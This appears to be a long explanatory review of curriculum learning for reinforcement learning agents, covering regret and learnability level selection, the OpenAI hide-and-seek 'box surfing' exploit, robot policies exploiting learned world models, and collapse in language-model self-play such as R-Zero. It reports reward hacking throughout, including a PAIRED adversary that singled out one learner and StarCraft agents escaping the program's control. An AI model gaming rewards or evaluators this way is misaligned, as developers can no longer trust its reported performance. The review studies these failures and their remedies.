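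*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) introduced an earlier fix, SAMPLR, for a related problem. When a teacher changes how often the goal is to the left of a fork, the learner adapts to the teacher's frequencies instead of the real ones. SAMPLR corrects this by training on simulated transitions that follow the real frequencies, so the learner would turn left if the goal is usually on the left in reality. But Beukman and colleagues object that SAMPLR assumes the teacher still samples everything that occurs in reality, which a teacher stuck on A doesn't do.

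ReMiDi seems to have remained a proof of concept. Later researchers have mostly cited the problem but changed the teacher in other ways. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a version of the regret game converges if the teacher's objective includes an entropy bonus. The bonus also weakens stagnation, because the teacher's best response then gives each level a share of training proportional to exp(regret/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. In the example above, with α = 0.1, B would get about 6 per cent of training instead of disappearing, but the rest would still be wasted on the two forks.

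Monette and colleagues could compute exact regret in Minigrid, and with it their method did much better than any other on the hardest solvable mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, where they could not compute regret, their method outperformed earlier methods only when it used learnability as the score. Exact regret can therefore still be the better score where little of it is irreducible. Mead and colleagues also kept the ordinary minimax regret game as their theoretical basis in 2026.

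*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for keeping regret. It describes a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse can earn a high average return by learning to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. A regret-maximising teacher would move the cheese, since the mouse's regret is highest when the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an approximately minimax regret policy avoids this mistake, while a policy with a nearly maximal average return may not. Their main theorem assumes that the learner can see the whole level. When it can't, the guarantee weakens to allow for the regret that no fixed policy can avoid.

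### Does learnability avoid the problem?

Rutherford and colleagues cite regret stagnation as a reason to select levels by learnability, p(1 − p), and Mitsides and colleagues adopted that score for Craftax. No experiment seems to have tested the score on levels like A, but its definition implies that it can fail there too. The table also includes the earlier coin-toss level, with a gate added in front of the goal.

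| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability | Can the learner improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with a hidden goal (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Gate that opens on a coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Maze (B) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | Yes |

Learnability ranks both hopeless levels above the maze. The gate's regret is correctly zero, because the best policy depends on the same coin and also succeeds half the time. This holds only if the teacher compares average returns. If the teacher treats the highest return so far as the best achievable, the gate's regret stays at 0.5 forever.

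Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic environments, which excludes the gate. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, make the same restriction for language models. They score tasks by the variance of the model's results, reasoning that mixed results on a deterministic task mean the model can improve, and they leave tasks with chance outcomes to future work. But this restriction doesn't exclude the fork, which is also deterministic. The goal never moves within a level, and the results vary only because the learner has to guess.

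A learnability teacher may still be less likely than a regret teacher to keep the learner at the fork. If the learner comes to turn left 90 per cent of the time, both forks score 0.09 for learnability and the teacher will prefer the maze. A regret teacher would instead pick the right-hand fork, where regret has risen to 0.9, and push the learner back towards an even guess. A learnability teacher can't escape the gate in the same way, because the success rate there stays at 0.5 whatever the learner does.

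A more direct remedy is to measure whether practice helps. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a small language model on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and found that problems with similar initial success rates could improve very differently. They classed about 41 per cent of the problems as learnable, based on how their success rates changed during training. A model trained only on those problems reached the same final accuracy as one trained on the full set in 3.6 times fewer steps, not counting the full training run needed to identify them.

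Their cheaper method, TRAJVAL, trains briefly on a small sample, tests the model on every problem before and after, and computes

score = (1 − early success rate) × max(0, late success rate − early success rate).

A coin-toss level would score 0, apart from sampling noise, because its success rate doesn't rise. A level that the learner can master only after learning something else would also score 0. Zhou and colleagues give every problem a minimum chance of selection, but they compute the scores once, before the main training run, and choose from a fixed set of problems. A teacher that keeps generating levels would have to repeat the trial training for each new batch.

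## Why do learners exploit the simulator instead of learning the intended skill?

Even on well-chosen levels, a learner may raise its return by exploiting a flaw in the simulator and never learn the intended skill. The best-known example is hide-and-seek, which OpenAI's agents played for hundreds of millions of episodes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reported six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, and the fifth depended on a quirk in how the simulated agents moved.

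### A game of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated playground with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents are spheres that can push themselves around, grip the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view.

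An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and no agent receives any reward. After that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 per step while all of them are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents get no direct reward for touching a box or a ramp.

Both teams in the game train by self-play, with no separate teacher, so each team's current strategy determines what the other has to learn next. One team's gain is the other's loss, so each is in effect a minimax adversary for the other. The table gives approximate timings.

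| Episodes so far | New strategy | Problem it creates for the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Hiders need a way to stay out of sight |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Seekers have to get past the boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | Hiders have to keep the ramps away |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Seekers have to get in without moving a ramp |
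| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | Hiders have to keep the boxes away too |
| Later | Hiders lock all the spare boxes before building | |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no way into the shelter with both ramps locked far from it. The seekers found a way in after about 270 million more episodes.

Locking the boxes only partly protected the hiders from surfing. Their average reward kept falling after they learned to do this, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues doubted that this playground would produce a seventh stage, since it allows only a limited range of strategies. Like POET's obstacle courses, it would eventually stop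 producing anything new.

### How an agent surfs on a box

A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and moves onto the box. It then grips the box and pushes itself towards the shelter. The box slides across the floor with the seeker on top because this simulator applies the force of a movement action directly to the agent's body, whether or not it is touching the ground, and a gripped object moves with the agent. The seeker then jumps from the box into the shelter. A person standing on a crate and holding its edges couldn't travel like this, because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

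The agents found other exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an early version of the playground that had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. By this account, the hiders always won. Packt Hub's 2019 summary of OpenAI's own list of exploits instead describes hiders running off with a box, and only in rare cases.

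The developers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10, a penalty ten times as large as the most it can earn in one step.

Hiders also learned to force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at an angle, which put it out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

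### Was box surfing a failure?

One reading is that surfing was a failure of the curriculum. The seekers were supposed to learn to use objects as tools, but surfing works only where an agent can push itself along in mid-air. The hiders' response has the same weakness, since they spent much of their preparation time locking boxes to prevent surfing, which wouldn't be possible under realistic physics.

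The other interpretation is that competition worked as intended. The seekers broke no coded rule, since the movement action did what the developers had programmed it to do. A seeker must also complete a long sequence of steps to surf, and it earns no reward until it sees a hider. Surfing gave the hiders a new problem to solve, which restarted a curriculum that had been stuck since they learned to lock the ramps.

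OpenAI's descriptions support both readings. Baker and colleagues count surfing among six stages of progress, but they also list it first among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. OpenAI's blog post presents the six strategies as a success, including some "we did not know our environment supported". In its launch tweet, reproduced by The Sociable, OpenAI said the agents had learned to "break our simulated physics".

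Surfing broke no rule, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because running away forever broke no rule either. Hiders who never stopped running made the seekers' task impossible, as a minimax adversary tends to do, and left neither team anything further to learn. Surfing had a counter-strategy, so training could continue.

Surfing kept the curriculum going, but that doesn't show it taught a useful skill. Baker and colleagues wanted behaviour grounded in physics and relevant to people, and by that standard surfing was an exploit. They also tested agents on other tasks and found little relation between the stage an agent had reached and how well it handled objects.

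A simple experiment could show how much each strategy depends on the quirk. Researchers could change the simulator so that agents can push themselves only while standing on the floor or on something fixed, then have the trained teams play again without further learning. Seekers that rely on surfing should no longer be able to get into the shelter, but hiders should still be able to build one.

### Does a curriculum make exploits more likely?

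Learners also find exploits on fixed tasks, and Dharna and colleagues describe several. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. In battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

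A curriculum may still add to the risk. The seekers could rely on climbing ramps until the hiders locked the ramps away. After that, exploiting an obscure flaw in the simulator worked better than any ordinary strategy the seekers knew, and training went on long enough for them to find it. On a fixed task, there is little reason to keep training once the learner has solved it.

A teacher could also steer learners towards a flaw in the simulator. If PAIRED's antagonist found an exploit that worked only on certain levels and the protagonist missed it, those levels would appear to have high regret, and the adversary would receive more reward for building them.

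That case is hypothetical, but Dharna and colleagues report a related one, in which Dennis and colleagues tried a version of PAIRED that let the adversary change the resistance of a simulated robot's joints during an episode. The adversary appeared to tell the two learners apart. It applied much stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the performance gap that rewarded both the adversary and the antagonist, and training failed. The researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised the learners, though the two may have begun to visit different situations. The exploit depended on the curriculum, because a fixed task has no adversary to collude with.

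However, varied levels can make some exploits less useful, because a trick that depends on one layout earns little reward when the layout keeps changing. An opponent may also learn to block an exploit, as the hiders did. A teacher that selects levels by learnability would drop a level once an exploit let the learner succeed every time. But it would then treat the level as mastered, and the learner would stop practising the skill it had bypassed.

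None of this evidence shows how often learners exploit simulators. Dharna and colleagues set out to collect surprising stories, so they left out training runs in which nothing odd happened. Baker and colleagues compared their agents with others that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, but they measured movement and performance on other tasks rather than exploits.

A fair test would train several groups of seekers with the same simulator, reward, network and number of episodes, and repeat each condition many times. One group would face hiders that keep learning, a second would face a frozen team that already locks the ramps, and a third would face a frozen team that builds shelters but does not touch the ramps. The researchers would plant several known flaws in the simulator, record every use of them, and compare how many runs in each group exploited a flaw and how soon.

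If seekers learned to surf on boxes as often against hiders that lock the ramps but have stopped learning as against hiders that are still learning, the difficulty of the task would be enough to explain the exploit. Competition would matter only because it had produced that task. If seekers learned this more often against hiders that are still learning, something about the changing sequence of tasks would also be contributing.

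### Patches, penalties and random layouts

The most direct remedy is to find and fix the flaw, which requires someone to watch the agents. In the StarCraft experiments, rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they looked at the agents' behaviour. They then changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI couldn't take over.

A patch removes only the flaw that someone has noticed. The hide-and-seek agents kept finding other flaws after the developers had enclosed the playground. Patching can also cut the curriculum short. If Baker and colleagues had corrected the movement action, the sequence of strategies might have ended at ramp defence.

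Some simulator rules hide a flaw without fixing it. Simulations of walking robots often end an episode when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where researchers looking for varied ways of walking removed this rule from a simulated humanoid. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along the ground with its hips, its feet almost never touching the floor.

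Penalties reduce the reward for certain behaviour without changing the simulator. Baker and colleagues tested several versions of a penalty in a variant of hide-and-seek with 50 food pellets. Seekers earned a reward of 3 for each pellet they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but during the preparation phase the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes.

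The game already included a penalty for hiders that went too close to the outer wall, which the researchers had added to keep them near the food. They then varied when it applied:

| When hiders paid for being near the wall | Training samples before the strategy emerged |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, but the hiders found the strategy every time. When the penalty applied throughout, they stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. The penalty discouraged standing in one place but didn't fix the underlying flaw, which was that hiders could move opponents who couldn't resist. Penalties can also discourage the behaviour a designer wants, as when walkers on POET's courses stopped in front of obstacles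 to avoid the penalty for falling.

Randomising the walls helped agents move past one crude trick, but also led them towards box surfing. With random walls, agents reached all six stages even when each team had one member and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, one-on-one games stopped at two stages, and in some of them the hiders ran away behind boxes that they carried as shields.

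Randomising the layout couldn't prevent surfing, because the movement action was the same in every layout. Randomisation can make an exploit unreliable only if it varies the part of the simulator that contains the flaw. The developers hadn't foreseen surfing, so they had no particular reason to vary that part.

### Exploits in learned worlds

The flaws in hide-and-seek were in code that people had written and could correct. A world model learns its rules from data, so its errors are harder to list in advance. They tend to occur in situations that were rare in its training data, and a learner trained to maximize reward may learn to exploit them.

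Dharna and colleagues recount an early case from 2018, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a world model, a learned imitation of the video game Doom. The agent had to survive monsters that throw fireballs. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some episodes and extinguished fireballs as they began to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The agent could also read the world model's internal state, which made the flaws easier to find.

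*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in robot policies trained inside a model that generates video of what a robot's cameras would see. Such a model may show the gripper picking up an object when the real gripper would miss. A second network judges success from the video, so training rewards a movement that would miss. The errors build up because each stretch of video depends on the one before. They also get worse as training changes the policy, since its actions become less like those in the video model's training data.

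In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy inside a world model trained on human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. The model often predicted success where the real robot would have failed. As the policy exploited these errors, training became unstable and its success rate on the real robot fell.

To fix this, Yin and colleagues trained the world model on a wider range of events. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on the scene, and a robot attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision, producing many slips, collisions and missed grasps. Fine-tuning inside a world model trained on this data improved real-world success by up to 65 per cent. The team collected 30 hours of robot play and only 6 hours of demonstrations, but quantity doesn't explain all of the benefit. With 6 hours of each, the model trained on play already predicted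 missed grasps more accurately than the one trained on demonstrations.

WoVR limits the mismatch between the policy and the world model. It starts some imagined episodes near a critical moment, such as the point where the robot usually fails, so the world model has fewer steps in which to make errors. Partway through training, it also updates the world model with new attempts collected from the improved policy.

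The real-world tests used two robots, with three tasks per robot and 30 attempts per task. On the first robot, average success rose from 51 per cent after imitation learning to 80 per cent with WoVR. WMPO, an earlier method that also trained inside a world model, reached about 65 per cent. On the second, less precise robot, average success was about 16 per cent after imitation learning, 29 per cent with WoVR and 19 per cent with WMPO. WoVR also used a better video model than WMPO, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing exploits.

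*HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses another model to score each imagined segment for signs of hallucination, and lowers the reward for segments that score badly. This depends on the scoring model, which may miss some kinds of hallucination.

A mathematical result suggests that no learned world can be entirely safe from exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two models of how an environment responds to actions, such as a simulator and reality. Let J be a policy's expected return in reality and J′ its expected return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

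J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

Training in the simulator would then favour π′, even though it is the worse policy in reality. Box surfing fits this definition if π′ surfs, π doesn't, and the policies are judged under realistic physics.

The paper proves that such a pair always exists when the set of possible policies is rich enough, unless the simulator and reality rank all policies identically or every policy earns the same return in one of them. Limiting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such pairs. The proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and it shows only that a misleading pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, or training may never come across the pair.

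The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the result of any action. No two policies can be reversed by more than ε in both the simulator and reality if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. If δ falls to 0.0001, H rises to 101. The simulator must therefore be a hundred times more accurate to allow planning about nine times further ahead, which helps explain why WoVR benefits from short imagined episodes.

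Other researchers have tried to correct the world model where exploitation is most likely. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two imagined episodes and asking which is more physically realistic. In one example, a path through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps around it. People asked which path is better might choose the shorter one and so reinforce the exploit, but they would probably reject it if asked which is more realistic.

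Each comparison carries little information, so RENEW concentrates them where several copies of the world model disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted moves from about 88 to 97 per cent, while the same number spread evenly raised it to 93. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, and people may be less consistent. The tests also measured prediction accuracy rather than whether a trained agent stopped exploiting the model's errors, and one remaining error, such as a gap in a wall, may be enough for an agent to exploit.

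*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses an adversary to find where a simulator differs from the true environment. The adversary's reward is the simulator's prediction error, so it learns to reach the situations where the predictions are worst, and the simulator then trains on data from those situations. On continuous-control tasks, this reduced errors in the regions that matter most to a policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method still needs data on how the true environment behaves in those situations, which may be slow or dangerous to collect with a physical robot.

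## Why do language models that write their own problems repeat themselves?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models that wrote their own problems settled on a few kinds, often within one or two rounds of training. They shouldn't run out of tasks as POET did with its short list of numbers, because a language model can describe almost any mathematics problem. Most of the evidence comes from R-Zero, a self-play system developed largely at Tencent, and from later attempts to repair it.

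### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one language model and trained one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The proposer sees no example problems. Its instructions ask for a new competition problem that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. Each iteration has four stages:

1. The proposer writes questions and the solver answers each one ten times. Training updates only the proposer, for five steps.
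2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions.
3. The solver answers each candidate ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The program keeps the question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.
4. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The proposer earns the most when the solver's answers are split. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is

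uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|.

| Matching answers out of 10 | Calculation | Reward | Does the solver train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 − 2 × \|0.5 − 0.5\| | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 − 2 × \|0.7 − 0.5\| | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × \|1 − 0.5\| | 0 | No |

Like learnability, the reward peaks at one half, but p̂ measures agreement between answers rather than success, because the loop has no correct answers to check against. If ten answers all differ, p̂ is 0.1 and the reward is only 0.2. Huang and colleagues point out that a question with so little agreement is often ambiguous or ill-posed.

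A second term discourages copies. The program compares the wording of all the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases, and puts similar questions into clusters. Each question then loses the share of the batch that its cluster takes up:

reward = max(0, uncertainty reward − cluster size / batch size).

In a batch of 128, a question in a cluster of 32 loses 0.25, while a question with no near-copies loses less than 0.01.

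Three iterations raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests by about 6.5 points, to 49.1. Without the repetition penalty, the score was only 45.8. But the 4-billion model got worse in the fourth iteration, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first. Wrong pseudo-labels are one likely cause, though Huang and colleagues found no particular error rate at which the decline began. They suggested a loss of diversity as another cause.

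### How one template keeps earning reward

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) gives examples of the questions that R-Zero repeats. Several ask for the smallest positive integer n for which xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by a given polynomial. The answer is 2 for x² + x + 1, 3 for x³ + x² + x + 1, and 7 for x⁴ + 1. A solver can find all three answers the same way, by factorising xⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

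If the solver's answers to such questions split evenly, each new polynomial earns an uncertainty reward of 1. The formula doesn't account for how often the proposer has used the template or whether the solver learned anything from it.

The repetition penalty does little to stop this. It compares wording, so a reworded copy may land in a different cluster, and it covers only one batch at a time. The training algorithm, GRPO, weakens the penalty further. GRPO only compares rewards within a small group, so a penalty that applies equally to every question cancels out. For example, if a batch contains 128 questions that all use the template, in four wordings with 32 questions each, every question loses 0.25 and earns 0.75, which doesn't push the proposer to change. The same is true if all 128 questions fall into one cluster and earn 0. A different kind of question would earn much more, but a proposer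 that has converged on one template rarely writes anything else.

The proposer can keep reusing a template even as the solver improves. Its reward falls to 0.2 when nine of the ten answers agree and to 0 when all ten do, but it can often split the answers again by choosing larger numbers or adding a condition, without finding a new topic. It can also abandon a template and return to it several iterations later, when the batch contains no earlier copies. Some variants may keep the answers split indefinitely, such as a question in Mishra's sample that asks for the smallest n for which xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1, when no such n exists.

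*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) contrasts language models that write their own problems with self-play in board games. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a player generally has to find a strong position to challenge an improving opponent. No such rules determine whether a written question is difficult. The proposer only needs wording that makes the solver's answers disagree with one another, and it can find such wording without learning what makes a question hard.

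### Most of the collapse happens in one iteration

To see when proposers narrow their range, Dineen and colleagues ran the R-Zero loop for five iterations with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The proposer and solver started from the same model each time. Unlike in the original R-Zero, the solver trained on the proposer's answer to each question rather than its own majority answer.

Nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second iterations. The proposer's entropy, the effective number of question types and an estimate of how much a model could learn from the questions hardly changed after that. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so they did not detect the collapse.

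Over the same iteration, the study's "mean difficulty" figure rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. The study doesn't define the figure, but higher values appear to mean easier questions. Dineen and colleagues compare it with 0.7, the upper limit on solver accuracy for training questions, and describe the danger as a collapse onto "trivially easy problems". By the fifth iteration, only 6.4 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's questions fell within the solver's training range of 0.3 to 0.7.

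The questions are far from competition level. One from the fifth iteration is how many batches Sarah needs to bake 60 cookies if every batch uses all five of her trays and each tray holds 12 cookies, so the answer is one.

These results suggest that a proposer can keep repeating itself even when repetition brings little reward. R-Zero's formula gives only 0.16 to a question on which 92 per cent of answers agree, and Dineen and colleagues' version gives nothing to questions outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. A template may have been well rewarded at first and then become too easy as the solver improved. To move away from it, the proposer would need rewards for other kinds of question, but GRPO compared only four questions at a time. If 6.4 per cent of questions receive any reward, all four will receive none about 77 per cent of the time, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. This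 estimate ignores the repetition penalty and assumes that the proposer writes similar questions during training.

Huang and colleagues had found the opposite trend: the questions got harder. They tested one fixed solver on questions from three successive iterations, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference, and its score fell from 59 to 53 and then 47 per cent. But they used only questions that had passed the difficulty filter, which removes the easiest ones. The proposer's full output could have become easier even as the questions that passed the filter became harder.

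### Removing words at random

Dineen and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by blocking the proposer from using parts of its vocabulary. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a new random selection of 15 or 25 per cent of tokens for each batch, but never those needed to format the question and answer. It does this both when the proposer is training and when it writes questions for the solver.

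This makes it hard to reuse a template that depends on exact wording. If a phrase needs ten different unprotected tokens, all ten will be available in about 20 per cent of batches at the weaker setting and 6 per cent at the stronger one. The proposer can replace missing tokens, but the replacements may be missing from the next batch.

The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five iterations. Each result is an average of three runs.

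| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Self-play with the full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Self-play with 15% of tokens removed | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Self-play with 25% of tokens removed | 36.5 | 43.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, ordinary self-play added only half a point to the untrained model's score, while the stronger dropout added nearly five. Over 80 per cent of the stronger dropout's advantage over ordinary self-play came from three small competition tests with 100 problems in total. The best evidence from a large test is OlympiadBench (910 problems), where the score rose from 23.1 to 27.7. On MATH-500 (500 problems), it fell slightly, from 69.9 to 68.1.

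The stronger dropout also made the smaller model's questions more varied, but its solver did worse than with no dropout. Dineen and colleagues think that a small model can't work around so many missing words. With the weaker dropout, the smaller model's solver did one point better than with ordinary self-play, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

Variety may not explain all of the larger model's improvement either. At that size, two existing methods for keeping the proposer's entropy from falling raised the solver's score to about 41.5, although they barely changed the length or make-up of the questions. Dropout also increased the number of questions in the useful range of difficulty from 510 to 1,408, so the solver had more questions it could learn from as well as more varied ones.

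Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the self-play loop. They had GPT-5-mini solve every problem in the final sets written by the 8-billion-parameter proposers and kept the problems where its answer matched the stated one, between 20 and 31 per cent of each set. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. The model scored 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on questions from ordinary self-play, and 41.3 after training on questions written with dropout.

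This supports the claim that dropout improves the questions. The repetitive set was still useful, since it raised a new model's score by eight points after an outside model had removed questions with doubtful answers. A curriculum can stop improving a solver that has trained on the same templates for several iterations and still improve a new model considerably.

Simply making the proposer's choices more random by raising its sampling temperature didn't work. When Dineen and colleagues set the temperature to 1.5 or above, the proposer couldn't write enough valid questions to fill a batch. Dropout also failed to help when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver. The solver's average score fell from 38.8 to 37.4, possibly because the questions were already poorly matched to its ability.

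### Two illusions of diversity

Vocabulary dropout doesn't check whether two questions require the same reasoning. Li, He and colleagues (2026) address this in *R-Diverse*. They observed that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested the questions were becoming more varied, while two other measures of repetition rose. They call this a "diversity illusion" and distinguish two forms.

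The local illusion arises because the penalty covers a single batch, so questions that differ from one another may still repeat those from earlier iterations. The surface illusion arises because the penalty compares words. One question might give the number of heads and legs in a farmyard and ask how many rabbits and how many chickens there are. Another might give the number of vehicles and wheels in a car park and ask about cars and motorcycles. The questions share few words, but the same pair of equations solves both.

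To counter the local illusion, R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions that passed a difficulty filter. It penalises a new question for resembling its closest match in the memory and for resembling the whole collection on average:

memory penalty = ½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

Suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.35 on average. The penalty is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. The uncertainty reward in R-Diverse peaks at 0.5, so the penalty is half of the highest possible reward. The average term matters because a question can differ from every earlier question and still belong to a topic that many of them cover.

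The memory also supplies 30 per cent of the solver's training questions. This replay helps the solver retain what it learned earlier while the penalty pushes the proposer towards new material.

R-Diverse counters the surface illusion by having a separate coding model turn each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The function uses neutral names such as x and y, and it keeps the numbers apart from the method. A second model converts the function into a list of numbers for comparison. The farmyard and car park questions should then look almost identical. R-Diverse compares questions this way both within a batch and against the memory.

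Li and colleagues compared R-Diverse with R-Zero on seven mathematics tests:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three iterations | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five iterations | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three iterations | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.6 | 56.5 |

By the fifth iteration, the smaller model had lost almost all of its gains from R-Zero. With R-Diverse, both models improved in every iteration. This steady improvement is stronger evidence than a single final score, although five iterations are too few to show that it would continue.

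Removing the memory component from R-Diverse lowered the smaller model's score from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison of solution methods lowered it to 50.5. Both versions still scored far higher than R-Zero did after five iterations. Either component alone therefore seems to prevent most of the decline, assuming these tests also ran for five iterations.

R-Diverse reduced repetition without eliminating it. GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors. The share it classed as duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent by the end for R-Zero, and fell from 59 to 53 per cent for R-Diverse. These figures are probably high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count any two problems that use the same core technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the difference between the two systems is more informative than either system's figures alone.

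Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing solutions as code suits mathematics but may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise. For instance, there is no obvious way to write an answer about the causes of a war as a Python function.

### Rewarding questions on rare topics

R-Diverse penalises questions that resemble past ones, while Mishra's system, Prism, gives the proposer extra reward for questions on topics it has rarely covered. To define the topics, Mishra took about 12,500 problems from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition problems written by people, and used a language model to convert each problem into a list of numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the problems into 128 clusters, which often correspond to familiar topics such as number theory or probability.

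Each new question belongs to the nearest cluster. Prism keeps a running count of the questions in each cluster and carries it over from one iteration to the next, with older questions gradually counting for less. The reward is

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−cluster count / average count)).

The difficulty score peaks at 1 when 75 per cent of the solver's answers agree, and is zero below 50 per cent and above 90 per cent. At the peak, the combined score is 6 for a question from an empty cluster, about 2.8 for one from an average cluster, and almost exactly 1 for one from a cluster with 50 times the average count. Because the formula multiplies difficulty by rarity, a trivial question gets a combined score of zero however rare its topic is.

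Prism also creates a new proposer from the latest solver in every iteration. R-Zero continues training the old proposer, which carries its habits forward.

Mishra counted how many clusters each proposer's questions reached:

| Proposer | Clusters used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% |
| Prism | 107 | 42% |

R-Zero's training narrowed the range of topics compared with the untrained model. One cluster contained 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average and more than a third of the total, and almost all of them were versions of the polynomial question. Prism reversed the trend, but partly because the same clusters determined both the reward and the measurement. Mishra recommends checking the result with an independent measure.

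The human-written problems also qualify the claim that the system teaches itself. Mishra says that Prism is not strictly free of outside data. Prism doesn't train on the problems in MATH, but they determine which topics it treats as rare, and a type of problem absent from MATH has no cluster of its own.

Prism's solver scored highest on six of seven benchmarks against five competing methods. It beat R-Zero by about four points on both AMC and Minerva Math, scoring 61.3 and 56.6. Mishra describes rerunning R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, but the scores given for R-Zero match those published by Huang and colleagues to the last decimal place. If they are the published scores, differences in the training set-up could explain part of the gap.

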